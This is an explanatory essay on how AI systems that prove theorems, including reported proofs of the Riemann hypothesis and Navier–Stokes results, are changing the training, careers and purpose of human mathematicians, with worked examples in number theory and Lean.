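# How AI That Proves Theorems May Change the Training, Motivation and Role of Human Mathematicians

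## How mathematicians have been trained and judged, and what AI can now prove

Mathematicians make precise claims about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects, and then try to prove them. Until 2025 people did almost all of the proving. Since then large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have also begun to prove new results. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 and was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

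The change has led mathematicians to argue about what students should still learn, why anyone should do research and who should get the jobs. Much of the argument concerns the two ways they have used proofs, to establish what is true and to judge one another.

### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A conjecture is a precise claim that nobody has yet settled. A proof is a chain of logical steps that ends at the claim, and a claim with a proof is a theorem. One counterexample, a case in which the claim fails, is enough to refute a conjecture.

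Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports a small example from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. Told that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard needs no calculator to reject the answer, because two odd numbers never multiply to an even one. The proof takes a few lines. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Then

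(2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1 = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1,

which is again one more than twice a whole number, and therefore odd. The argument covers infinitely many pairs at once, which no amount of multiplying could do. It also gives the reason, and someone who has grasped the reason can rebuild the proof from memory.

Research proofs are long, and the proof of a major theorem can run to hundreds of pages and take months to explain. The author submits the proof to a journal as a paper, and the editor asks one or more experts, called referees, to judge whether the argument is correct and the result deserves publication. Referees had too little time even before AI, and *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes how machine-written papers add to their load. Lauren Williams of Harvard University told Castelvecchi that an AI proof can look convincing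 even when it contains an error that takes an expert a long time to find.

A formal proof avoids most of that labour. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice someone writes the proof in a special language and a computer checks every step. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. In Lean, the theorem about odd numbers looks like this:

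```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_times_odd (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Odd (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨2 * a * b + a + b, by ring⟩
```

The text between "theorem" and ":= by" states that if m and n are odd, so is their product. The last three lines are the proof. Two rewrite m and n as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and the third supplies the number 2ab + a + b and leaves the algebra to a built-in routine. The first line of the file loads Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have already put into Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean gets faster to work with as more people use it, because they can reuse what others add to the library.

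The computer can check that a proof establishes the statement it is given, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when the exponent n is three or more. A careless Lean version that lets a, b and c be zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who reads Lean would spot this mistake, but for some modern theorems a person has to read thousands of lines of definitions to check the statement.

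Buzzard therefore asks four questions about any claim that a proof "is checked in Lean". Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean gets through it without errors? Does the code prove exactly that statement, or only a similar one? And does the proof depend on a bug in Lean itself? The last question mainly concerns the kernel, the small program inside Lean that checks every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding kernel bugs in 2026. Lean's developers advise people to run important proofs through several independently written checkers, since two such programs will rarely share a bug.

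Formal proofs are also much longer than the human versions, and specialists call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it cited a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to the library. Formalizing on that scale used to require teams of volunteers, but AI can now do much of the writing. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify a paper.

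### From a first degree to a permanent post

Details vary by country, but the usual route to a research career takes well over a decade. It begins with an undergraduate degree of three or four years. Students learn theorems proved long ago and practise by proving small ones in exercises and exams whose answers the teacher already has. A few publish a paper, though nobody expects them to.

Students first have to prove something new during the PhD, which takes roughly three to six years. A supervisor usually proposes the first research problem. Choosing it well is difficult because it must be unsolved, yet a beginner must have a fair chance of solving it in a year or two. It is often a special case of a larger question or an extension of the supervisor's own work. The student's theorems make up the thesis and then the first published papers. The next employer judges the student mostly on these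 theorems and the supervisor's letter of recommendation.

That employer normally offers a postdoctoral position, a fixed-term research job of one to three years, and many people hold two or more in a row. Hiring committees look at an applicant's papers, the journals that accepted them, and letters in which senior mathematicians describe how hard or surprising the theorems are. In the current debate, the term "early-career mathematicians" refers to graduate students and postdocs, who do research but have no permanent post.

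The next step is what Americans call a tenure-track job, which becomes permanent after a trial of about six years if the university approves. The department asks outside experts for written opinions, which mainly discuss the theorems the candidate has published. Teaching also counts, though usually for less at research universities.

From the PhD onwards, a theorem has both added to knowledge and been evidence that its author could do mathematics, because until recently there was hardly any way to get a theorem without doing the mathematics. A good enough result could secure a career. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, writes that months earlier, a young mathematician who resolved any one of three problems that AI resolved around July 2026 would have earned a prominent publication and a tenure-track job.

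### AI results from July 2025 to November 2026

- July 2025: at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students, several AI models solved five of the six problems, which is a gold-medal score. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems worked without human help, but on puzzles with known answers.
- February 2026: in a challenge called First Proof, mathematicians posed ten questions from their own unpublished research and gave entrants a week. AI systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Only one solution came with a Lean check, and in May it was still unclear whether some of the others were right.
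- April 2026: ChatGPT solved Erdős problem 1196 for Liam Price, an amateur who had not yet been to university. The Erdős problems are more than 1,000 questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), and this one concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Specialists had always begun by translating it into probability theory, and ChatGPT found a way through without doing so.
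- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This is the result with the 18-page proof, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites it as an autonomous contribution to research.
- 19 July 2026: Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, found with Claude. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map should be reversible. Alpöge's map has determinant −2 everywhere and yet sends three different points to one. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem.
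- 1 August 2026: OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of them on Erdős problems. Outsiders could not tell how far people had steered the work.
- 8 September 2026: mathematicians using both Anthropic and OpenAI models settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They showed that a smooth flow under a suitable outside force can break down in finite time. It was the first of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems to fall in 20 years. Howlett calls the mix of models "opaque", so the human share is hard to judge.
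- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released 722 papers at once. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a count by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. People therefore contributed little to most of them beyond the question.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the product of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

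By Buzzard's count on Xena, about 45 per cent of the October papers came with Lean code. A sign error invalidated three of the papers without any. In about 38 cases, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and computers have checked every step. Alpöge published it as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. The hypothesis says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this puts the tightest possible limit on the error in a formula for estimating how many primes lie below any given number.

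Volunteers answered Buzzard's four questions within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the answers. The proof uses Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Mathematicians are only starting to work out why the proof works.

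Well-placed people did not foresee the Riemann proof even a few months ahead. In May 2026 AI models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that a hundred pages was beyond them. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls planning slides early that month to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful. In July Buzzard still thought that a delicate 150-page proof was out of reach. Written versions of the Riemann proof run to more than 250,000 pages. Current claims that AI cannot do a particular kind of mathematics risk being wrong in the same way.

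### What the announcements leave out

Mathematicians can't judge from any of this how likely an AI system is to solve the next problem, because they also need to know how many problems it failed to solve. If a company reports ten solved problems, the success rate is 50% if it tried twenty but only 0.2% if it tried five thousand. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, probably the best-known living mathematician, emphasized this in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026.

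Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists four things that Tao found missing. Companies announce successes but not failures, so the public has "a numerator without a denominator". They often do not disclose how many attempts they made or what the computing cost. They do not publish the prompts, so readers cannot tell whether an expert user supplied part of the insight. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the published literature on which the model trained. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had been comparing different models on the same problems.

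A few groups have reported how many problems their systems attempted as well as how many they solved. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two. A supervisor might give a doctoral student a problem of roughly that size. Another group ran a proof-searching system on harder material, 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. First Proof's organizers changed their method for a second round and ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and seven of the ten problems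 received at least one passing grade.

FrontierMath Erdős is the most careful attempt so far to measure how well AI solves important open problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched it on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. He picked only conjectures that he judged would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean within 72 hours and a budget of $300, with no human guidance or internet access. In the first test of five models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3 per cent) and the other four models solved none.

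OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scores 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. High scores on solved problems are evidently a poor guide to success on open ones.

The 3 per cent probably understates what the model could do. A correct argument earns nothing unless the model also formalizes it, which can cost more than finding it. The budget also limited the result. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures, including one that Erdős first considered in 1931, at the age of 18. But those efforts used over $220,000 of computing, including 172 failed attempts on 56 other conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, given the official budget and success rate.

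The launch score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had fixed the list in August, so nobody could later have added problems that happened to suit AI. A quarter of these hard, well-studied problems were solved in about two months. How much money and how many failed attempts this took is still mostly unknown outside the companies.

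## Why learn what others have already proved

A current AI model can state nearly every theorem in an undergraduate mathematics degree, prove it and apply it to a new case. A student can reasonably ask what they would gain by learning these theorems.

Mathematicians tend to give four answers:

- People need old results as material for new ideas.
- They need them to judge whether a machine's answer is right or relevant.
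- Understanding is the purpose of mathematics, and theorems are a by-product.
- Mathematical knowledge dies out unless each generation learns it again.

All four assume that knowing why a theorem is true adds something to knowing that it is true. A short example shows what it adds.

### Two ways to know one theorem

There are infinitely many prime numbers. Suppose Anna has looked this up and trusts it, while Ben has worked through Euclid's proof, which is over two thousand years old. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one:

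N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1.

For any finite list of primes, let N be the product of those primes plus 1. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides N. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so N has one that is not on the list. Therefore, no finite list contains all the primes. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, calls the proof beautiful because it needs only one simple construction.

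Ben can now avoid the common mistake of thinking that N itself must be prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. He also knows that the next prime after the first n primes can be no larger than N, a limit that Anna's fact doesn't give her.

The bigger difference appears when the question changes. Some primes, such as 3, 7 and 11, leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Anna's theorem doesn't settle whether there are infinitely many of these, but Ben can adapt the proof to show that there are. He takes any finite list of them, multiplies them together, multiplies the result by 4 and subtracts 1. The new number is odd and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Each of its prime factors is also odd, so it leaves remainder 1 or 3. If they all left remainder 1, their product would too, so at least one must leave remainder 3, and it can't be on the list.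 Starting from 3, 7 and 11, Ben gets 923 = 13 × 71, and 71 is a new prime that leaves remainder 3.

If he tries the same trick for primes that leave remainder 1, it fails. Starting from 5, he gets 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. Ben can see which step broke, because two numbers that leave remainder 3 can multiply to one that leaves remainder 1. The usual repair is to square first, as in (2 × 5)² + 1 = 101, and use another old theorem, that every odd prime factor of n² + 1 leaves remainder 1. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) similarly describes how a learner can go further, even when a computer has checked a proof, by finding where a hypothesis is used and adapting that step when the hypothesis changes.

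Anna could have asked a model all these questions and would probably have received correct answers. The four arguments are about whether having to ask leaves her worse off.

### Material for new ideas

Ben needed a second theorem to repair his proof, and research often works like this on a larger scale. The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a related point in a 1999 thought experiment, retold in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026), about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would ruin mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while they search for proofs. If the oracle gave them the answers, they would no longer have a reason to invent anything.

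Unlike Rav's oracle, today's models supply proofs as well as verdicts. Some of these proofs, such as ChatGPT's solution of Erdős problem 1196, use methods that people had missed. Knowing the standard approach may even have held specialists back on that problem.

Models can also draw on far more of the existing literature than a person can. David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, estimates in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that a professional mathematician reads a few hundred articles in a career, less than 0.1 per cent of the literature. He calls the discoveries that could be made just by connecting published results the "Overhang". His own best idea turned out to be essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he thinks a good language model might have spotted the similarity before he knew where his work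 was leading.

This leaves people the task of deciding which new concepts are worth having. Collas argued in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026) that no system yet chose definitions in this way, but he would not bet against one doing so. The argument that people should learn old theorems because they will need them for new ideas is therefore only as strong as the prospect that people will keep having ideas that models don't. After the autumn of 2026, I would not advise a student to base a career on that prospect.

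### Judging whether an answer is right

Srivastava points out that nobody can use a theorem without knowing what its hypotheses and conclusion mean and when the hypotheses hold. Lean does not remove this need. Collas cites David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who discovered midway through a project that Lean had accepted a statement that was not the theorem they meant to prove. Functions in Lean return arbitrary "junk" values where they would normally be undefined (dividing by zero gives zero, for instance), and this convention had changed the meaning of the statement while every proof remained valid. Noticing such an error requires knowing the intended theorem.

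However, this is mainly a reason to learn definitions and statements. The volunteers who verified the Riemann proof did not need to follow its argument. Long before that, mathematicians relied on proofs they had not absorbed. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that people use although nobody expects any one mathematician to hold the whole proof in mind.

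In practice it is hard to learn what a theorem means without learning something of why it is true. Ben knows that 30,031 is not a counterexample because he knows what Euclid's construction guarantees. Moradifam also warns that models give plausible, confident explanations even when they are wrong, and a person who knows no proofs would struggle to notice. But catching errors becomes a weaker reason to learn proofs as models make fewer mistakes.

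### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

The best-known defence of understanding as the purpose of mathematics is *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) by William Thurston (1946–2012), an American geometer who had won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in the subject, in 1982. He wrote it in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained in 1993 that mathematicians, including Thurston, were announcing results without publishing full proofs.

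Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He chose not to start with how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that their purpose is to produce theorems. He observed that people new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes, then find that the list doesn't give them the understanding they wanted. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof reflected the same desire for understanding, because few people really doubted the result but people wanted a proof they could understand.

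William Thurston thought understanding a concept took much more than reciting its definition. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, and the graph's appearance under ever stronger magnification. Then he jumped to number 37, which almost no calculus student could follow, to show that the list has no natural end. He remembered working to absorb each idea and reconcile it with the others. A reader who can get such a list from an AI model in a second still has to do that work.

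Thurston also described what happened to his first field, the study of foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, rather like the pages of a book. As a young researcher he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about them, including one that settled which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying foliations.

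He believed that interesting questions remained, and blamed two other things. First, his papers assumed a background few readers shared, so newcomers found the main proofs very hard to learn. Second, he had thought that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and, in a system that rewards theorems, to prove some of their own.

When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he did the opposite. He sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained his way of thinking in many talks, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. Other people found their own proofs, and the field flourished. He concluded that they had needed his way of thinking more than his proof.

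These are one man's recollections of two fields that also differed in other ways, so they can't show that the rapid succession of theorems drove people out of the first. But they make it plausible that people can leave a field while good questions remain. Collas reads the story as a warning about speed, since no machine was involved and AI can now produce results much faster than Thurston did.

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy had taken nearly the opposite view in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He wrote that a mathematician's function is to prove new theorems, and that "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." He considered his own book a confession of weakness, written because he was past sixty and no longer had the energy for research. On Hardy's view, learning an old theorem is mainly preparation for proving a new one, so much of the reason to learn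 it disappears once machines prove the new ones. A student would still have a reason to learn Euclid's proof on Thurston's view, because such understanding is the purpose of mathematics.

Thurston returned to the subject in October 2010 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. In *What's a mathematician to do?*, an anonymous student called muad asked what someone without special talent could contribute when people like Gauss and Euler seemed to create all the mathematics that counted. Thurston answered, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He thought even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly for the ideas people developed while trying to prove it, and he added that people could never run out of ideas to clarify.

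Andy Putman, another mathematician in the same thread, worried that such answers played down original work. Mathematics is so large, he wrote, that even fairly ordinary people have plenty of room for original insights. In 2010 that was probably more comforting to a student than Thurston's answer. AI has since made Putman's claim much less certain, but it has not weakened Thurston's answer.

### Theorems as residue

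Collas, an arithmetic geometer in Kyoto, bases an argument about AI on Thurston's view. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematical work. They are the part that universities and funders can count, and machines can now produce them easily. In his view, the product of the work is understanding, which each person has to rebuild by going through the ideas. A machine's proof, on this account, adds nothing to mathematicians' understanding until somebody has followed it.

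OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes result runs to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines of Lean. Shortly after its release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it, according to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster of the Courant Institute explained the main ideas of his own machine-assisted work on the problem to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

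A result can be useful to people who don't understand why it is true. A bare counterexample can save people years of trying to prove something false, and an engineer can rely on a theorem without following its proof. Thurston himself accepted that people sometimes want a result only so that they can quote it. Some versions of the argument therefore go too far, such as Schwer's (2025) claim in *The meaning of doing mathematics* that true statements nobody understands are useless.

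Thurston did not speak for the whole profession. In *As Thurston Says?*, Hanna and Larvor complain that writers on education quote his 1994 essay as a neutral description of mathematics, when he was defending his own conduct against a serious accusation. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to other people's needs. Mathematicians also disagree about what makes a proof good. In an experiment described by Hanna and Larvor, 112 mathematicians rated a proof from a book of famously elegant ones, and a majority placed it below the midpoint for beauty.

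"Understanding is the purpose" is therefore a value judgment, and people can reject it. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, dislikes the idea that mathematicians should search for something meaningful that machines have left them. Mathematics also owes its standing to scientists and engineers who use it to understand what they are doing. If they come to rely on AI instead, he argues, the subject will lose much of its legitimacy, however much mathematicians enjoy understanding it.

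### Knowledge that has to be relearned

In his MathOverflow answer, Thurston also explained how mathematical understanding decays. Experts retire and die, or move to other subjects and forget. They write their ideas down in symbols, and recovering the ideas from the symbols is much harder than writing them down. This had partly happened to foliations by 1994, when Thurston thought that few mathematicians still understood the subject as it had stood in its best years.

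But the loss was not permanent. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reports that researchers have revived some of the old problems, and that Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and proved unexpected new theorems. The papers had survived, and at least one specialist could still learn the ideas from them. An AI model trained on the same papers and able to answer questions about them might make such revivals easier.

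*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) argues that people need ample opportunity to study mathematics to achieve its purpose, whatever one thinks that purpose is. That seems right for any goal that people must reach themselves. But it gives them a reason to keep the tradition going only if they already value human understanding. The argument also does little to show how many people need to study mathematics, since a fairly small group of specialists might be enough to keep a subject alive.

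### What a perfect explainer would change

Now that people have calculators, few can still work out a square root by hand or use a table of logarithms, and hardly anyone minds. The skill of working through proofs might be lost in the same way.

Schwer replies that schools still teach multiplication tables, and compares skipping the hard parts of mathematics to running a marathon without the shorter training runs. Moradifam argues that a calculator harms students only if they get it before they understand place value and basic operations. Psychologists have studied the underlying habit of handing mental tasks to tools, which they call cognitive offloading. Both arguments are sensible about training, but training prepares students for later work. If a machine will do that work too, the training needs another justification.

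The objection gets stronger once the machine can explain. Moradifam notes that models are increasingly able to compare approaches, diagnose flawed arguments and write fluent explanations. Many defenders of human mathematics assume instead that AI will only give answers, as a calculator does, and leave the explaining to people. If a model never made a mistake and could suit its explanation to any reader, why would Anna learn anything before she needed it?

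Most of the reasons for learning old theorems would no longer hold if such a machine existed. Anna would not need the theorems as material for new ideas if the model had better ideas than she did. She would hardly need them to check its answers, though she would still have to know what she wanted to ask. The tradition would be safe enough as long as the model could teach it to anyone who became curious.

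The claim that understanding is the purpose still holds, because an explanation achieves nothing until somebody follows it. If Anna asks why there are infinitely many primes that leave remainder 3, and works through the reply until she could adapt it herself, she has learned what Ben learned. The perfect explainer makes learning easier for her, but she still has to do it. If she only skims the reply, she may think she understands it better than she does, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Moradifam fears that students will mistake a system's fluency for their own understanding. Bessis compares learning to exercise, since people still go to the gym even though industrial robots are far stronger than they are.

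A proof like Euclid's is valuable for its idea, whereas people who calculated square roots by hand wanted only the number. The comparison with calculators is fair for the many proofs that contain pages of routine estimates or case-checking, which nobody would miss.

Anyone who wants to understand mathematics still has a good reason to learn what others have proved. That reason is much weaker for an engineer who only needs to apply a theorem, and it does not settle how many people a university should pay to understand mathematics.

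## How a checked proof becomes something people understand, and how that can fail

A Lean check settles whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to do most of the work of understanding it. They revisit the new result, simplify the argument, prove it again by other means and connect it to what they already know. Koberda calls this work digestion in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026). It has always been slow, and AI now produces correct proofs much faster than people can digest them.

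### The stages after a solution

Terence Tao described the steps from solving a problem to understanding the solution in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which he wrote up as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He began with a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and asked what would go wrong if people pursued nothing else. They would produce wrong solutions, like the purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians with public email addresses receive, so somebody has to verify each solution. A verified proof may still be one that nobody can explain, so its authors also have to communicate it. Other people then have to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, somebody has to build it into the definitive theory that textbooks teach, a step Tao calls canonicalization.

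| Stage | Who does it now | What AI speeds up | What piles up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | People, AI models, and the two together | Finding arguments and trying many routes | Proofs that nobody has checked |
| Verify | Referees, proof checkers, and people who check the formal statement | Writing Lean code and finding errors | Correct proofs with no readable account |
| Communicate | Authors, increasingly with AI drafts | Grammar, formatting and first drafts | Papers waiting for referees |
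| Digest and accept | Referees, editors, seminar audiences and other researchers | Screening out weak submissions | Published results that nobody uses |
| Canonicalize | Authors of surveys and textbooks, over many years | Very little, in Tao's view | Results that never reach a textbook |

If AI speeds up only the first two stages, the queues at the others get longer. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". He expects mathematics to move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, with more correct proofs than people have time to absorb. Journals, prizes and rules about who proved a result first all date from when proofs were scarce.

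### Where a proof gets stuck

Verification has sped up the most, for both human and AI work. On the day Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

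The proof that a computer checks can also differ from the one people read. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its Lean proof. The theorem is still true, because Lean accepted a proof of it. But anyone who studies the written proof to understand the theorem is studying an argument that no computer has checked.

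The next difficulty is the writing. Tao finds that AI text is almost flawless in grammar and layout but often gives too much detail on trivial steps and too little on the new idea, which it may even obscure. It also tends to leave out how the result relates to earlier work. He expects models to improve at this, but thinks they could then err in the opposite direction by writing too smoothly.

When a human author has struggled with a step, the paper usually shows signs of it, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls these signs "natural friction", and readers can use them to see where to slow down. In his lecture, he showed a page of a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain that he had covered with annotations as a frustrated young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and in time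 he sought them out. If a model polished Bourgain's paper, it would be easier to read, but readers might learn less from it.

Authors cannot do much to speed up acceptance, because it depends on other people. Journals rely on editors and referees who work mostly unpaid and without credit. Plus Maths reports Tao's remark that nobody gets a medal for refereeing. Tao would let AI tools screen submissions for missing proofs or incoherent writing, much as journals already screen for plagiarism, but he does not think they can replace human referees. He also proposes that no journal publish a result, even one with a formal proof, unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

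The rule would protect referees from papers that their authors don't understand. It would also keep some true and useful results out of journals, such as counterexamples that nobody can yet explain. That loss seems acceptable as long as people can still find such results elsewhere, for example in a public registry of Lean proofs.

Canonicalization is the slowest stage and, in Tao's view, the most valuable. Mathematicians restate a theorem in its natural generality and replace its first proof with the right one. An example is the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are among large numbers. Two mathematicians proved it independently in 1896, with long arguments. In 1980 Donald Newman found a much shorter proof, and in 1997 Don Zagier published a four-page account of it. A graduate student can now learn a proof of the theorem in an afternoon or two, while a specialist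 once needed weeks.

People outside mathematics depend on this stage most. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, Tao said in his lecture that engineers and physicists want the textbooks and don't dig through recent research papers. AI companies also depend on this stage, because they train their models on definitions and theories that people took centuries to refine.

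### How long it would take to read everything

A rough calculation shows how far the stages have drifted apart. Suppose that an expert needs 40 hours to read a new research paper properly and explain it to others. OpenAI released about 700 papers on 6 October 2026. Reading them all would take

700 × 40 = 28,000 hours,

or about 16 years for one person who works 1,750 hours a year.

Both numbers are open to argument. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, note that the papers belong to nearly 400 families of related problems. If one reading covered a whole family, the total would fall to about 16,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. But 40 hours is far too little for a major theorem. When Thomas Hales proved in 1998 that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible, the referees spent years on the proof and gave up before checking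 all of it.

Mathematicians can easily manage 28,000 hours once. If 700 of them took one paper each, they would finish in a week. But some of the papers have only a handful of qualified readers, who also have other work. If a company released a batch this size every month, nearly 200 experts would have to read full-time all year.

A smaller queue existed before October. Tao reported in August that the online catalogue of Erdős problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for them.

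### The unit distance result

People can also digest a proof very quickly. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that its model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and within about three weeks people had rewritten the proof, sharpened it and begun to use it.

A suitably scaled square grid of n points has slightly more than n pairs that are exactly one unit apart. For every fixed ε above zero, the number of such pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of any arrangement of points. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero.

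*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof that is also somewhat simpler and more general, and makes the main idea easy to pick out. The points come from a number system larger than the ordinary fractions. Each such system has a size called its root discriminant, and the larger this is, the fewer unit distances the construction gives. The proof therefore uses ever larger number systems whose root discriminant stays bounded. Algebraists had known since the 1960s, from work by Golod and Shafarevich, that such systems exist. A specialist can remember this idea and try it on another problem.

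Others soon built on the result. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians behind the *Remarks*, gave a definite value for δ in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). A MathOverflow discussion of the best possible exponent began on 21 May. By 6 June someone had posted data for an improved bound, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

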